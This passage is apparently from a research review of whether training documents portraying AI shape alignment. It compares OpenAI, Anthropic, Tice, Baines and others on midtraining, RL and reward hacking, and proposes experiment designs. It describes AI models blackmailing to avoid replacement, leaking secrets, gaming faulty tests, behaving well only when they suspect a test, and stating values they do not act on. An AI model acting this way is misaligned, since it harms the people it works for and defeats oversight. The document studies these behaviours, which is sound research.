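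To change the fallback behaviour directly, Anthropic trained base models on synthetic documents before any chat training. Some were fictional stories about AIs that act in accordance with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave. Others were blog posts, podcast transcripts and similar texts discussing the constitution. None of the stories was about blackmail. Many showed an AI having an ordinary but difficult conversation and narrated its reasons and inner state, to show why it acts as it does.

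Training on a large set of these documents, with an emphasis on the stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. When the team varied the amount of constitution documents, the rate kept falling up to 350 million tokens, the most they tried. Fine-tuning alone, on only 3 million tokens of chats in which the model advises users facing ethical dilemmas, lowered Claude Sonnet 4's average misalignment rate on three such tests from 22% to about 1%.

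Anthropic then tested persistence with four versions of a Haiku-class model:

- one with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and no documents;
- one with constitution documents, then the same fine-tuning;
- one with the documents, then high-quality conversations about avoiding harm;
- one with the documents, then conversations about the model's own values.

All four versions went through RL on tasks designed to teach harmlessness. According to Anthropic, the versions that began more aligned stayed more aligned throughout, both on the blackmail tests and on a broader automated assessment. Only the comparison between the first two versions isolates the effect of the documents, because the other two also differed in fine-tuning. Anthropic describes the result in words and charts, and the text gives no figure for R.

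A separate Anthropic experiment varied the amount of fine-tuning. The team trained some models on 41 million tokens of documents about a model's specification (a written account of how it should behave), then fine-tuned them on between 1,250 and 80,000 examples of good conduct. These models did better than models with fine-tuning alone at every amount.

### How both results can hold

OpenAI's documents had little effect on agentic test results after RL, while Anthropic's had a large and lasting effect. The amount of text can't explain the difference, since OpenAI used about 340 million tokens and Anthropic's largest sets were about the same size. At least three other things differed between the two experiments.

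OpenAI used Tice's scenarios, in which an AI faces a choice and picks the good or bad option, whereas Anthropic's documents describe a whole character, with reasons for its conduct and many ordinary situations. A model may generalize from a character to unfamiliar tasks more easily than from a list of choices.

The RL also differed. Anthropic's rewarded harmless answers, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's rewarded correct answers regardless of conduct, so it did not reinforce the documents and could have taught the model to care mostly about success. The method of later training mattered a lot in Baines and colleagues' trading-ship experiment. Midtraining on a charter of rules raised rule-following by 34% when supervised fine-tuning came next, but by only 8% when the researchers used RL on the same task without letting the model reason first. When the charter-trained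 model could reason first, it often considered the charter's rules, and sometimes quoted them, before choosing the more profitable option anyway.

The tests also differed. Anthropic mostly measured blackmail and similar choices in fictional scenarios, while OpenAI's agentic tests included cheating on impossible programming tasks. Anthropic says its methods would not stop a model from learning to reward hack if the model's RL tasks encouraged it. On blackmail, the one scenario both companies tested, the results agree. OpenAI's model with good documents behaved better than its model with bad documents, and both behaved better than the model with neither.

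Geodesic Research, the group behind Tice's study, has since adopted a similar view. It calls alignment pretraining "not a one-size-fits-all solution" when production post-training follows, and thinks RL on long, difficult tasks may be the most important source of misalignment. It now studies how to prepare a model so that its good behavior lasts through that RL.

### The salience explanation

OpenAI proposes salience as the reason bad documents helped about as much as good ones on the chat tests. Any text about alignment, however the AIs in it behave, would make the subject more prominent in the model, which would then learn good conduct more efficiently in later training. For example, a model that has read thousands of articles about AIs disabling safeguards might treat a request to speed up a program by deleting a safety check as a safety question, while a model that has read none might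 consider only the program's speed.

Cameron Tice, the lead researcher on the earlier study, largely agrees. Tice thinks the OpenAI result shows that most of the effect came from making alignment concepts more salient, and little from giving the model a persona with good traits. But Tice interprets the experiment more hopefully than OpenAI does. The documents' effect on the matching questions persisted through heavy RL, and scores improved on chat and on some of the agentic tests closest to the documents' scenarios. Tice also notes that the team made the dataset in about three days to answer a narrow question, and expects better documents to do more in agentic settings.

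Salience would explain why Tice's model with bad documents throughout training finished below the ordinary one after post-training. It can't be the full explanation, because the slant of the documents also mattered in several experiments. On Tice's questions, good and bad documents still had opposite effects after OpenAI's RL. Tice's models trained on bad documents late finished worse than the ordinary model. Baines and colleagues gave identical, ambiguous fine-tuning to models trained on documents about either following the charter or maximising profit, and each group overwhelmingly followed the motive in its documents.

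Greater salience is not always an improvement either. Hu and colleagues found that after post-training, documents about a cheating Claude and documents about an honest Claude both increased reasoning about reward, though the cheating documents increased it more. Some of the documents about an honest Claude described following the user's intent as the best way to maximise reward.

The chat results have other possible explanations. A model that has read hundreds of millions of tokens about AIs under test may have become better at recognising tests, and so behave well only when it suspects one. OpenAI raises this possibility and suggests measuring it. The extra text might also have helped regardless of its subject, since OpenAI's third model received no documents. Comparing the neutral arm described earlier with one that reads the same amount of unrelated text would test this. Salience is the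 better explanation if only writing about AI helps, but if unrelated text helps as much, the subject is irrelevant.

### Crossing the documents with the RL

The OpenAI and Anthropic experiments used different documents, RL and tests, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. A crossed design would vary each separately. Researchers would start from one base model and train some copies on Tice's good scenarios and others on constitution documents and stories like Anthropic's. They would then put copies of each resulting model through either RL on mathematics and coding or RL on harmlessness. Each type of RL also needs a control model trained on unrelated text. They would run both companies' tests on every model.

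The table gives the gap that each explanation predicts between models with good documents and their controls on agentic tests.

| What explains the difference | Scenarios, then maths and coding RL | Scenarios, then harmlessness RL | Constitution documents, then maths and coding RL | Constitution documents, then harmlessness RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The documents | No gap | No gap | Gap | Gap |
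| The RL | No gap | Gap | No gap | Gap |
| Both are needed | No gap | No gap | No gap | Gap |
| The tests | Gap on blackmail only | Gap on blackmail only | Gap on blackmail only | Gap on blackmail only |

OpenAI's experiment resembles the first combination and Anthropic's the last. The middle two are the informative ones, because the explanations predict different results for them.

To test the salience explanation at the same time, the researchers would add bad scenarios and neutral writing about AI. That makes five kinds of text and two kinds of RL, or ten combinations. Checking whether the documents' effect depends on the RL means comparing two differences, which doubles the number of runs per combination:

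n = 4(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

With a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, detecting a 10-point change in the documents' effect takes about 5 runs per combination, or 50 in all. The runs all start from the same base model, so they require no new pretraining, but the answer holds only for that model.

The RL recipe could come from *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which studies what happens when RL rewards misbehaviour in models trained on a constitution. Its pipeline trains a model on constitution documents and then on example answers. It then applies RL on a mix of mathematics, coding and chat tasks, plus questions where another model judges the answers against the constitution. Removing the judged questions leaves RL on capabilities alone, so the two conditions can share most of their tasks.

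With more money, researchers should add a condition that uses both kinds of RL, as a commercial developer would, and another in which the grader sometimes rewards cheating. Hu and colleagues saw a suppressed effect return under that kind of grading. The kind of RL can also change a model's behavior without any documents. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic scenarios that rewarded beneficial traits, and the models improved on dozens of tests, including some on subjects outside their training. RL this broad might leave few situations in which earlier portrayals could still visibly affect behavior.

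All of these conditions concern added documents. None of the four studies measured the natural effect after RL, which claim (b) requires. Tice and colleagues have released their ordinary and filtered base models. They followed the Olmo 3 recipe for post-training but left its last stage, RL, for future work. Running that stage on both models would take little compute compared with pretraining. Because each model comes from a single pretraining run, the experiment could show whether the 14-point gap survives RL, but not whether the filter or chance produced the gap.

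## Testing whether later training data overrides earlier portrayals

The retained gap does not explain why a difference between two models survives one course of post-training and disappears in another. One possible reason is that a good answer can come from several motives. An assistant that writes a correct program may be trying to help the user or to get the highest score from its grader. If an example conversation fits both motives, training on it does not favor either, so the model's earlier expectations about AIs may determine which one it learns.

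If so, portrayals of AI could matter without showing up in ordinary tests. Two models might behave identically in every situation that resembles their post-training and differ only where the two motives call for different actions. The effect might also vanish once a few examples make clear which motive the developers want.

### One set of examples, two lessons

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that earlier training documents can change what a model learns from the same fine-tuning data. Some copies of an 8-billion-parameter base model first trained on synthetic documents that attributed an assistant's taste in cheese to a belief in affordability, and others on documents that attributed it to a fondness for American culture. The researchers then fine-tuned the copies on identical conversations in which the assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to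 Brie. The copies trained on the affordability documents went on to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. Those trained on the America documents took more pro-American positions on economics and culture.

The documents alone might have caused this. A model trained on a lot of praise for America may become more pro-American regardless of later training. Baines and colleagues tested for this by repeating the experiment on six models, with and without the cheese conversations. For each value, they subtracted the documents' effect without the cheese conversations from their effect with them. A positive result means that the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese conversations. Of the 12 results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five were indistinguishable from zero. The mechanism seems real but unreliable, at least at this scale.

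### How a small head start grows or dies out

Geodesic has published a toy model of how starting points affect RL. An AI chooses among three behaviours. Each behaviour i has a score θᵢ, and the AI chooses it with probability

pᵢ = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ)

If behaviour i earns reward rᵢ and the average reward is r̄, training changes its score at the rate

dθᵢ/dt = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

A behaviour gains ground when it earns more than the average, and it gains faster if the AI already chooses it often.

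Suppose behaviours A and B both earn the reward r and C earns less. Subtracting one score's rate of change from the other's gives

d/dt ln(p_A/p_B) = (p_A − p_B)(r − r̄)

This is positive whenever A is more likely than B, so A's lead keeps growing as long as the AI still sometimes chooses C. For example, suppose A and B each earn a reward of 1, C earns 0, and the AI starts out choosing A 12% of the time, B 8% and C 80%. By the time it earns the reward 95% of the time, it chooses A 77% of the time and B only 18%, even though A and B earn the same reward.

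Geodesic then looks at motives instead of behaviours. An aligned and a misaligned motive produce the same actions in training but different actions elsewhere. Runs that start with different mixtures of the two have identical training curves, but only the run that starts with more of the aligned motive behaves well in new situations.

The outcome changes in a version where cheating earns more than honest work. Cheating always earns 1, while an honest attempt earns 0.8 on average because the AI can solve only 80% of the tasks. If the AI starts with 15% honest attempts, 5% cheating and 80% failure, the score for honest work at first rises more than twice as fast as the score for cheating, because the AI tries it three times as often. Once nearly every attempt is honest, the average reward is about 0.8, so honest work no longer earns more than the average. Cheating still earns 0.2 more, so it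 becomes more common and eventually takes over. In this model, starting with more honest attempts than cheating delays cheating but doesn't prevent it.

Chance also affects the outcome, because real RL learns from a limited number of attempts at each step. In simulations with small samples, runs from the same starting point ended in different places, depending on what the AI happened to try early. Some runs learned to cheat from starting points that would be safe according to the equations alone.

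Geodesic warns that none of this proves anything about language models. The toy model has one task and three options, each with its own score, whereas a network's behaviours share parameters.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports a related result for behaviours that are very rare at the start. Whether RL finds a new action or only strengthens existing habits depends on how many groups of attempts contain a success with that action. Below a threshold the agent keeps its old habit, above it the new action spreads, and near it the outcome depends on chance. The experiment tested only one kind of conflict, in which an agent has to change course after its own failures.

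If the same holds for cheating, portrayals could have large effects that no ordinary test would detect. For example, one model might cheat successfully once in 100,000 attempts, and portrayals might raise that rate to once in 10,000 in another model. A test of a few thousand questions would most likely find no cheating in either. In an RL run of 80,000 attempts, the second model would produce about eight successful cheats to learn from, while the first would have only a 55% chance of producing any.

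### The trade-charter experiment

The clearest test of whether later data overrides earlier text is the trading-ship experiment by Baines and colleagues, in which models choose a crew for each voyage. Under the seven-rule charter, a crew qualifies if it has enough skill, holds any required specialty and has done fewer than three runs that week. Four tie-breakers then favour crews that have had less work recently, and none of the rules concerns price.

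The team midtrained each model on documents about AI dispatchers who follow the charter, documents about AI dispatchers who maximise profit by hiring the cheapest crew, or unrelated text as a control. After brief general instruction tuning, they trained each model on 8,192 example assignments. In the ambiguous version, the charter's crew was always the cheapest. The test used cases where the charter's crew was not the cheapest, and cost about 1.5 times as much on average.

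The table shows how often the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air (110 billion parameters, 190 million tokens of midtraining), picked the charter's crew.

| Midtraining documents | Ambiguous examples only | 2% of examples favour profit | 2% of examples favour the charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

When every example was ambiguous, the documents determined the outcome. The team then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples with ones in which the assistant violated the charter by choosing the cheapest crew. After this change, the charter-trained model followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%, and its lead over the control fell from 53 points to 8. Using a billion tokens of charter documents instead of 190 million raised the model's rate only from 13% to 17%.

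The 164 examples matter more than their number suggests, because the other 8,028 fit both motives and so don't help tell them apart. Suppose an ideal learner starts out 90% sure that dispatchers follow the charter. When the motives conflict, it expects a charter-follower to pick the cheapest crew by mistake 5% of the time and a profit-seeker to pick it 95% of the time. Seeing the cheapest crew picked in one conflicting example would change its odds from 9 to 1 in favour of the charter to about 2 to 1 against, and a second would change them to about 40 to 1 against. Neural networks don't learn this neatly, but the calculation explains why comparing 164 examples with 190 million tokens is misleading.

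The reverse test gave a less clear result. With 2% of examples favouring the charter, the profit-trained model still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%, while the control did so only 9% of the time after the same examples, so much of the documents' effect survived. Baines and colleagues note that this is the only case in which a model strongly resisted 2% of conflicting data. Their 27-billion-parameter model, with the same amount of profit documents, showed little resistance.

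The conflicting examples also came from the task in the test, so the experiment shows only that a few clear examples can override documents about the same task. Clear examples about programming might not override portrayals when a model has a chance to blackmail someone.

### Rules that the examples never showed

Post-training can't demonstrate every situation, so developers hope that midtraining will cover the rest. Two rules were missing from Baines and colleagues' fine-tuning examples. The charter documents raised compliance with those rules from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in the 27-billion-parameter model. Every model, including the control, learned the five rules that the examples showed.

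Much of the documents' effect came from their worked examples. The team replaced every worked example in a 12-billion-parameter model's charter documents with general description, then fine-tuned the model on ambiguous assignments. It picked the charter's crew 37% of the time, compared with 65% for a model whose documents included worked examples and 22% for the control.

A second setting gave a more worrying result. The team invented a fourth version of the Python programming language with eight odd rules, such as ending every line with two semicolons, and midtrained models on documents about it. They then fine-tuned the models on programs that used four of the rules and did not need the others. The largest model initially applied the four omitted rules in 75% of the tests written for them, but this fell to 68% after 256 fine-tuning examples and 50% after 1,024. In the smallest model, the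 rate fell from 48% to 9%.

Later training can therefore weaken what a model learned earlier without contradicting it. A model trained on a thousand programs in which an unusual feature never appears may learn that programmers don't use it. Post-training may weaken the influence of AI portrayals, good or bad, in the same way, by including many conversations in which nothing dramatic happens.

RL weakened the effect of the documents even when the examples were ambiguous, as the previous section described. A result from Geodesic's toy model may explain why. Before any task training, the charter-trained model picked the charter's crew in 26% of conflict cases and the cheapest crew in 32%. (In the rest, it picked another crew or gave an unreadable answer.) If the reward favors neither motive, the one that is stronger at the start should grow, and the profit motive was stronger despite the documents.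 This explanation fits the result, but nobody has tested it by varying the initial strength of the motives.

Most of these results come from one seed per condition and one fictional setting, which the team acknowledge is much simpler than real alignment problems. They also expect that frontier developers have better midtraining methods than the public ones the team used. Their instruction tuning used a tenth as many tokens as Olmo 3's post-training and included no preference training, so their pipeline still differs substantially from the commercial one that claim (b) concerns.

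### When the earlier documents hold up

Li and colleagues also have the strongest evidence that midtraining can shape behavior in situations very different from the fine-tuning examples. They wrote a specification that explains why a model shouldn't fight its own replacement, discusses how fear of termination can distort judgement, and borrows Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They midtrained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on documents about the specification, then fine-tuned them on short conversations that followed it. In the test, the model works as a company's email agent, discovers that it may be replaced, and can leak secrets or endanger an employee to prevent it.

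The misalignment rate fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3. Without the documents, fine-tuning on conversations with written-out reasoning reduced it only to 48% and 14%, respectively. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about one-fortieth as much fine-tuning data to reach the same rate. Given enough reasoning examples, though, Qwen3 did almost as well without the documents, and its rate ended near zero either way.

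Baines and colleagues then rebuilt this experiment and replaced some of the good example answers with bad ones. For Qwen2.5, the misalignment rates were:

| Share of bad examples | With documents | Without documents |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 44% |
| 2% | 31% | 65% |

They read this as further evidence that midtraining is fragile, because making 2% of the examples bad raised misalignment fivefold in the model with documents. But the same examples made the model without documents much worse too, and the gap between the two narrowed only from 38 points to 34. Judged by that gap, the relevant measure of the documents' effect, midtraining held up well. When 20% of the examples were bad, the model with documents had returned to 67%, its rate before any alignment training. Qwen3 reached that point only when 80% were bad.

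Li and colleagues' own test of bad examples made midtraining look even more robust, but Baines and colleagues found a problem with it. The curve for the model with documents started at about 50% misalignment, which left it little room to rise. Another part of the same paper gives 5% for that condition, and the released model scored 3%.

The results probably differ from those of the trade charter experiment partly because of the other 98% of the examples. In the Qwen experiment, these showed good conduct and so reinforced the documents, whereas in the charter experiment they were neutral, so the 164 conflicting examples were the only evidence about motive. The Qwen test also took place in a setting that none of the example conversations, good or bad, covered.

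### Post-training arms that separate the motives

These results mean that "full post-training" is too vague a description of a test condition. Researchers who compare a model pretrained on the ordinary web with one pretrained on a filtered corpus should put both through several kinds of fine-tuning, which are simple to build from programming tasks.

- Ambiguous: the tests that check each program are correct, so the model can pass only by solving the problem. A model that wants to help and one that wants to score well would give the same answers.
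- Conflicting, good: in 2% of the tasks the tests are wrong, and the example answer points this out to the user.
- Conflicting, bad: in the same 2%, the example answer games the tests.

Portrayals are most likely to affect behavior in the ambiguous arm, because the later training data doesn't show which motive is right. If the ordinary and filtered models behave alike even there, portrayals probably don't affect the choice of motive for this task. The arm with good conflicting examples measures how much clear data a developer needs to cancel the effect. The arm with bad conflicting examples imitates a common problem, since RL graders at AI companies sometimes reward cheating by accident.

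Two per cent is a convenient starting point, but researchers should vary the share of conflicting examples to find the one that halves the gap between the ordinary and filtered models. With 8,192 examples, shares of 0.1%, 0.5%, 2% and 10% mean 8, 41, 164 and 819 conflicting examples. Each arm also needs a test outside programming, to see whether the clear examples change the model's behaviour in general or only in programming.

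Detecting a 10-point change in the gap takes about 5 runs per combination, by the earlier formula for comparing two differences. Five pretrained models per corpus would be enough for all three arms, because a copy of each model can be fine-tuned in each arm. The experiment would need 10 pretraining runs, for roughly $350,000, and 30 much cheaper fine-tuning runs.

### What a model says and what it does

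After training on the 164 conflicting examples, the charter-trained model behaved like a profit-seeker but still spoke like a follower of the charter. Baines and colleagues quizzed it on all seven rules, asked it how it would choose a crew, and posed dilemmas from ordinary life, such as whether to order from the supplier favoured by a fairness policy or from a cheaper one. Its answers were almost the same as those of the model that had seen only ambiguous examples, so talking to the two models would not have revealed the difference in their behaviour.

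*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) found a similar split in an experiment closer to the subject of AI portrayals. Models that learn to reward hack sometimes become misaligned in unrelated situations (emergent misalignment). One remedy, inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to cheat but seems not to conclude that it is a bad character. Jose and Stastny tested whether documents could deliver the same message in advance.

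They generated about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, portraying a world in which AIs that find loopholes help their developers fix them. One document is a fictional *Scientific American* essay from 2035 about how researchers "learned to love the hack". They trained Llama 3.3, a finished 70-billion-parameter chat model, on an equal mix of these documents and ordinary text. Then they applied reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with faulty tests, which the model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into its code.

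The documents led the model to describe reward hacking favourably, keep to that view under hostile questioning and debate, and approve more of its own cheating. After RL, however, it was more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. The team scored each run on ten measures, including whether the model would blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. The four runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, where higher is worse, and the five without scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Inoculation prompting, by contrast, kept misalignment close to that of models that had never learned to cheat.

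Part of the difference between the models existed before RL, because the documents alone had raised the rate on the blackmail measure from about 0 to about 0.9. The researchers don't fully understand why, so they repeated the analysis without that measure. On the other nine measures, RL raised the average score from 0.298 to 0.432 for the model trained on the documents and from 0.265 to 0.298 for the model trained without them. The damage from RL was therefore about four times as large with the documents.

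Jose and Stastny explain this by distinguishing between creating a new association and breaking an old one. A model presumably learns in pretraining that cheating goes with other bad conduct, and their documents had to break that link. In a second experiment, they tried to create a link using 59 million tokens of documents claiming that AIs that reward hack also judge right and wrong purely by consequences. After the same RL, only the model trained on those documents gave markedly more consequentialist answers.

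The explanation is plausible, but the two experiments differ in more than whether the link was new. Reward hacking may be an unusual subject, because so much web text treats it as a sign of dangerous AI. The documents may even have strengthened the old link by mentioning cheating and alignment together so often. Jose and Stastny also used one model and one RL environment, and they think a larger or better-targeted set of documents might work.

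The result is evidence against one version of claim (c). Portraying a behaviour as harmless did not make it harmless, and the model's stated opinions did not reveal the harm.

Tice and colleagues have evidence that the old link doesn't come from portrayals of AI. They fine-tuned their four main models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. All four became broadly misaligned, including the filtered one, and no corpus consistently did better than the others. At least in small models, emergent misalignment doesn't need the writing about AI that the filter removed. Human villains, or bad advice in general, may be enough to teach a model that one kind of bad conduct comes with others.

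Every arm therefore needs two sets of tests, reported separately. The first consists of questions about what the model believes, what it would do and whether it approves of examples of its own conduct. The second consists of situations where acting on a motive has a drawback, as when the charter's crew was more expensive. Baines and colleagues varied the price of that crew. After ambiguous examples, the charter-trained model kept choosing the charter's crew as its price rose. After the 2% of conflicting examples, it chose that crew much less often as the price rose. Testing a range of drawbacks gives more information than a single test case, since two models may behave alike when good conduct requires little sacrifice and differently when it requires more.

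### Erased or hidden

If post-training has closed the gap between the ordinary and filtered models, the disposition that the portrayals created may be gone, or the model may still have it without showing it. The difference matters because companies and their customers keep training models after release, usually for reasons unrelated to safety.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, found that aligned models tend to return to their pretraining behaviour when fine-tuned further, a tendency they call elasticity. This is a reason to expect that later training hides the effects of earlier portrayals rather than removing them. In the theory, as summarised in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), the pull towards each dataset is proportional to its size. By the token counts for Olmo 3, that would make the pull towards pretraining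 about 130 times as strong as the pull towards post-training. If this is right, a model that learned from web text to expect bad conduct from AIs should drift back towards that expectation after enough harmless training.

Tice and colleagues tested this prediction with the harmless extra training described earlier. Misalignment stayed near its post-training levels, so they report no sign of elasticity and conclude that alignment pretraining robustly changes a model's final dispositions.

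The test was weaker than its size suggests. It can only detect a return to base-model behaviour in models that post-training had changed a lot. Post-training had lowered the ordinary model's rate by less than 4 points, so a complete reversion would have been hard to tell from noise. The models trained on bad documents late in training would be better candidates, because their rates had fallen by 20 points or more. The harmless data was also narrow. It included no long tasks using tools, and midtraining had already included its multiple-choice questions.

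A better version would run as follows.

1. Take the finished models from every arm, including the filtered one, and record the gaps between them.
2. Give all of them the same further training on varied harmless tasks, such as mathematics, office work and long programming jobs with tools. Save copies after 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens.
3. Repeat the tests of stated beliefs and of behaviour on every copy.
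4. Follow the gap between arms as well as the rate in each.

The last step is necessary because harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training in any model, regardless of its earlier training data. Suppose the ordinary model misbehaves in 6% of cases after post-training and the filtered model in 5%. If further training raises the rates to 14% and 13%, safety training has weakened in both models, and portrayals explain little of the increase. If the rates become 14% and 7%, post-training had hidden a difference that the portrayals caused.

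A gap that stays closed is weaker evidence that the disposition has gone, since some other kind of training might still bring it back. Hu and colleagues' models stopped reasoning about reward after safety training, then resumed under RL with a careless grader. Researchers can test for a remaining disposition by fine-tuning each model on examples of bad conduct and counting how many it takes to reach, say, a 20% misalignment rate. Shilov and colleagues used the same logic to show that unlearning had mostly hidden their model's knowledge of biology rather than removed it. If the ordinary model needs 50 bad examples and the filtered one needs 300, post-training did not erase the portrayals' effect.

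## Why results from affordable runs may not transfer to frontier models

Claim (b) is about commercial models, but the largest model that researchers have publicly pretrained without portrayals of AI has 6.9 billion parameters. To keep costs down, researchers use small models, add documents late in training and keep post-training short. Any of these shortcuts can make portrayals look more or less harmful than they would be in a frontier model (one of the leading labs' most capable models).

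### What a full-size run costs

Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens. Tice and colleagues used about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, to train a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has 10.1 times the parameters and 27.3 times the tokens, so it needs about 277 times the compute, or 5.5 million H100-hours. At the $1.75 per hour that Tice and colleagues assume, one run costs $9.7 million. Ten runs in each of two arms, enough to detect a 5-point effect if the standard deviation between runs is 4 points, would cost about $194 million.

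Most independent groups cannot do even one run of this size. Geodesic Research has access to Isambard, a British supercomputer with about 5,000 similar chips, but one run would occupy the whole machine for more than six weeks.

Large mixture-of-experts models can be much cheaper to train than other models of the same size, because each token passes through only some of the parameters. Nemotron 3 Super, the open model that Geodesic now mostly uses, has 120 billion parameters, but only 12 billion are active for any one token. If cost depends only on the active parameters, pretraining such a model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 950,000 H100-hours, or $1.7 million. Geodesic considers Nemotron roughly as capable as OpenAI's o4-mini, so a team could pretrain an ordinary model and a filtered one, both capable enough for agentic tests, for about $3.3 million.

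These figures exclude RL. Including it would double them if RL takes up half of training compute, as in the forecast that the AI Futures Project cites.

### Smaller models

Tice's models are the only ones pretrained without portrayals of AI, and they are too weak for agentic tests. They therefore can't show the behaviour that worries people most, such as a coding agent disabling a safeguard halfway through a job.

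A small model may also lack a stable idea of itself as an AI. Self-fulfilling misalignment requires a model to connect the words "you are an AI assistant" with what it has read about AIs. Those words made Tice's ordinary model behave worse, but they lowered the misalignment rate of Llama 2, a model of about the same size, from 44% to 30%. If larger models make the connection more reliably, experiments on small ones will underestimate the effect of portrayals. But larger models also learn more about how real assistants behave, which could weaken the influence of fictional ones.

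Results from small models are most likely to mislead when the training text is fiction. Training on novels rewritten to include kind AIs did little to improve alignment in Tice's models, and the team suggests that a 6.9-billion-parameter model may be unable to apply a lesson from a low-stakes story to a high-stakes decision. A larger model might be able to, whether the AIs in the stories behave well or badly.

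Baines and colleagues have the best public data on the effect of model size, from the experiment in which models learned a charter for dispatching trading ships. The table shows how often each model picked the charter's crew after ambiguous fine-tuning, with the control's rate in brackets.

| Model size | 5 million tokens | 19–20 million | 50 million | 190 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 11% (10%) | | 12% (9%) | |
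| 12 billion | 39% (29%) | 49% (18%) | 65% (22%) | |
| 27 billion | 48% (40%) | 46% (32%) | 62% (26%) | 75% (43%) |
| 110 billion | | 84% (53%) | | 90% (37%) |

The documents had almost no effect on the 4-billion-parameter model at any dose. The model could learn the task, since it followed the charter about 95% of the time when every fine-tuning example favoured the charter. However, when 2% of the examples favoured it, the model trained on 50 million tokens of charter documents followed the charter 26% of the time, compared with 11% for its control. This is a single run, but it suggests that a small model can learn something from such documents that the standard test doesn't detect.

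Above 4 billion parameters, the effect of the documents did not grow steadily with model size. The 27-billion-parameter model gained less over the control than the 12-billion one at every dose both received. The 110-billion model gained more than the 27-billion one, but it comes from a different family, and its run at 20 million tokens used an older recipe. Chance also makes these comparisons less reliable. The four controls for the 27-billion model differ mainly in how much unrelated text they were trained on, yet they picked the charter's crew between 26% and 43% of the time.

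The larger models also forgot fewer of the untaught rules in the team's Python experiment. But the team gave larger models more documents, in proportion to their parameter counts, so the difference could be due to model size, the number of documents, or both.

Model size also affects how long the effects of pretraining last. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples, such as safe answers, and then on up to 2,000 bad ones. Larger models' scores fell faster at first and more slowly later. They interpret this as a quick return to pretraining behaviour followed by resistance to moving beyond it. The pattern also strengthened with more pretraining data, across versions of a small model saved after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens.

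If both trends continue, portrayals would have a more lasting effect on frontier models than experiments at 7 billion parameters suggest. But the evidence is thin because it covers three sizes from one model family. A larger model may also simply learn more from each example, in which case its score would fall faster whatever its pretraining data contained. Ji and colleagues leave measuring whether the tendency keeps growing with size to future work.

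### Adding documents late

Independent researchers now prefer to add documents during midtraining rather than run full pretraining. Geodesic is making this switch because midtraining gave most of the benefit in its own study and lets it work with larger open models. Frontier labs also told it that they could adopt midtraining methods more easily. These are good reasons if the aim is to test claim (c), but midtraining cannot test claim (b) because it can't remove documents from a base model's earlier training.

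Whether late documents are a fair substitute for early ones depends on the kind of document. After post-training, and with no system prompt, Tice's models chose the misaligned option at these rates:

| Documents added | Ordinary corpus | Filtered corpus |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.9% | 30.8% |
| Good, throughout training | 13.2% | 15.6% |
| Good, midtraining only | 24.2% | 20.4% |
| Good, final stage only | 15.2% | 11.9% |
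| Bad, throughout training | 26.9% | |
| Bad, midtraining only | 44.6% | |
| Bad, final stage only | 45.7% | |

For good documents, the less expensive run gives nearly the same result as the full one. On the ordinary corpus, the model trained on them only at the end did almost as well as the one trained on them throughout, with about a tenth as many documents. The 2-point difference is probably smaller than the variation between runs, and on the filtered corpus the model trained on them only at the end did better.

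Bad documents left the finished model worse than the ordinary one only when they were added late in training, so the cheap version of the experiment gives the opposite answer. Real portrayals of villainous AIs are spread throughout a web corpus. If a second run confirms the reversal, a study that adds them only at the end could therefore get the sign of their effect wrong.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied timing with a different kind of text in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They added harmful web pages rewritten to explain the harm, example refusals, and markers that flag unsafe passages, starting after 0%, 20% or 60% of pretraining. In a fourth condition, they added none of these and the model read only safe text.

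With ordinary sampling, the base models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest, and the model that read only safe text was the least safe. Starting at 20% also produced the safest model after further fine-tuning on mathematics. But starting at 0% worked best with a decoding method that discards continuations likely to trigger the unsafe marker, so the best time to start depends on how people use the finished model.

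The models that started training on safety text earlier also received more of it, so the experiment varied amount and timing together. Sam and colleagues point out that safety did not rise steadily with the amount, which suggests that timing itself matters. Their tests measured compliance with harmful requests, so the result applies to portrayals of AI only by analogy.

### Order or content

Fabien Roger proposed a control that would separate the effect of when a model is trained on the documents from the effect of how many it is trained on. Researchers would take the ordinary base model and train it on exactly the documents that were included throughout the other model's pretraining. They would then give both models the same post-training and some harmless further training. Roger gave even odds that the effects of the late documents would last about as well as those of the early ones.

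Tice's late arms do not show whether the timing of the good documents matters, because they contained far fewer of them. The missing arm would add all 5.5 billion tokens of good documents late, mixed with as much ordinary text. Those 11 billion tokens are 2% of a full run and would cost about 400 H100-hours, or $700, before post-training. But good documents would make up half of the late block, compared with 1% of the text in the early version, so this arm would change their concentration as well as their timing. An arm that spreads all 5.5 billion tokens through midtraining, where they would make up about 10% of the text, would help show whether concentration matters.

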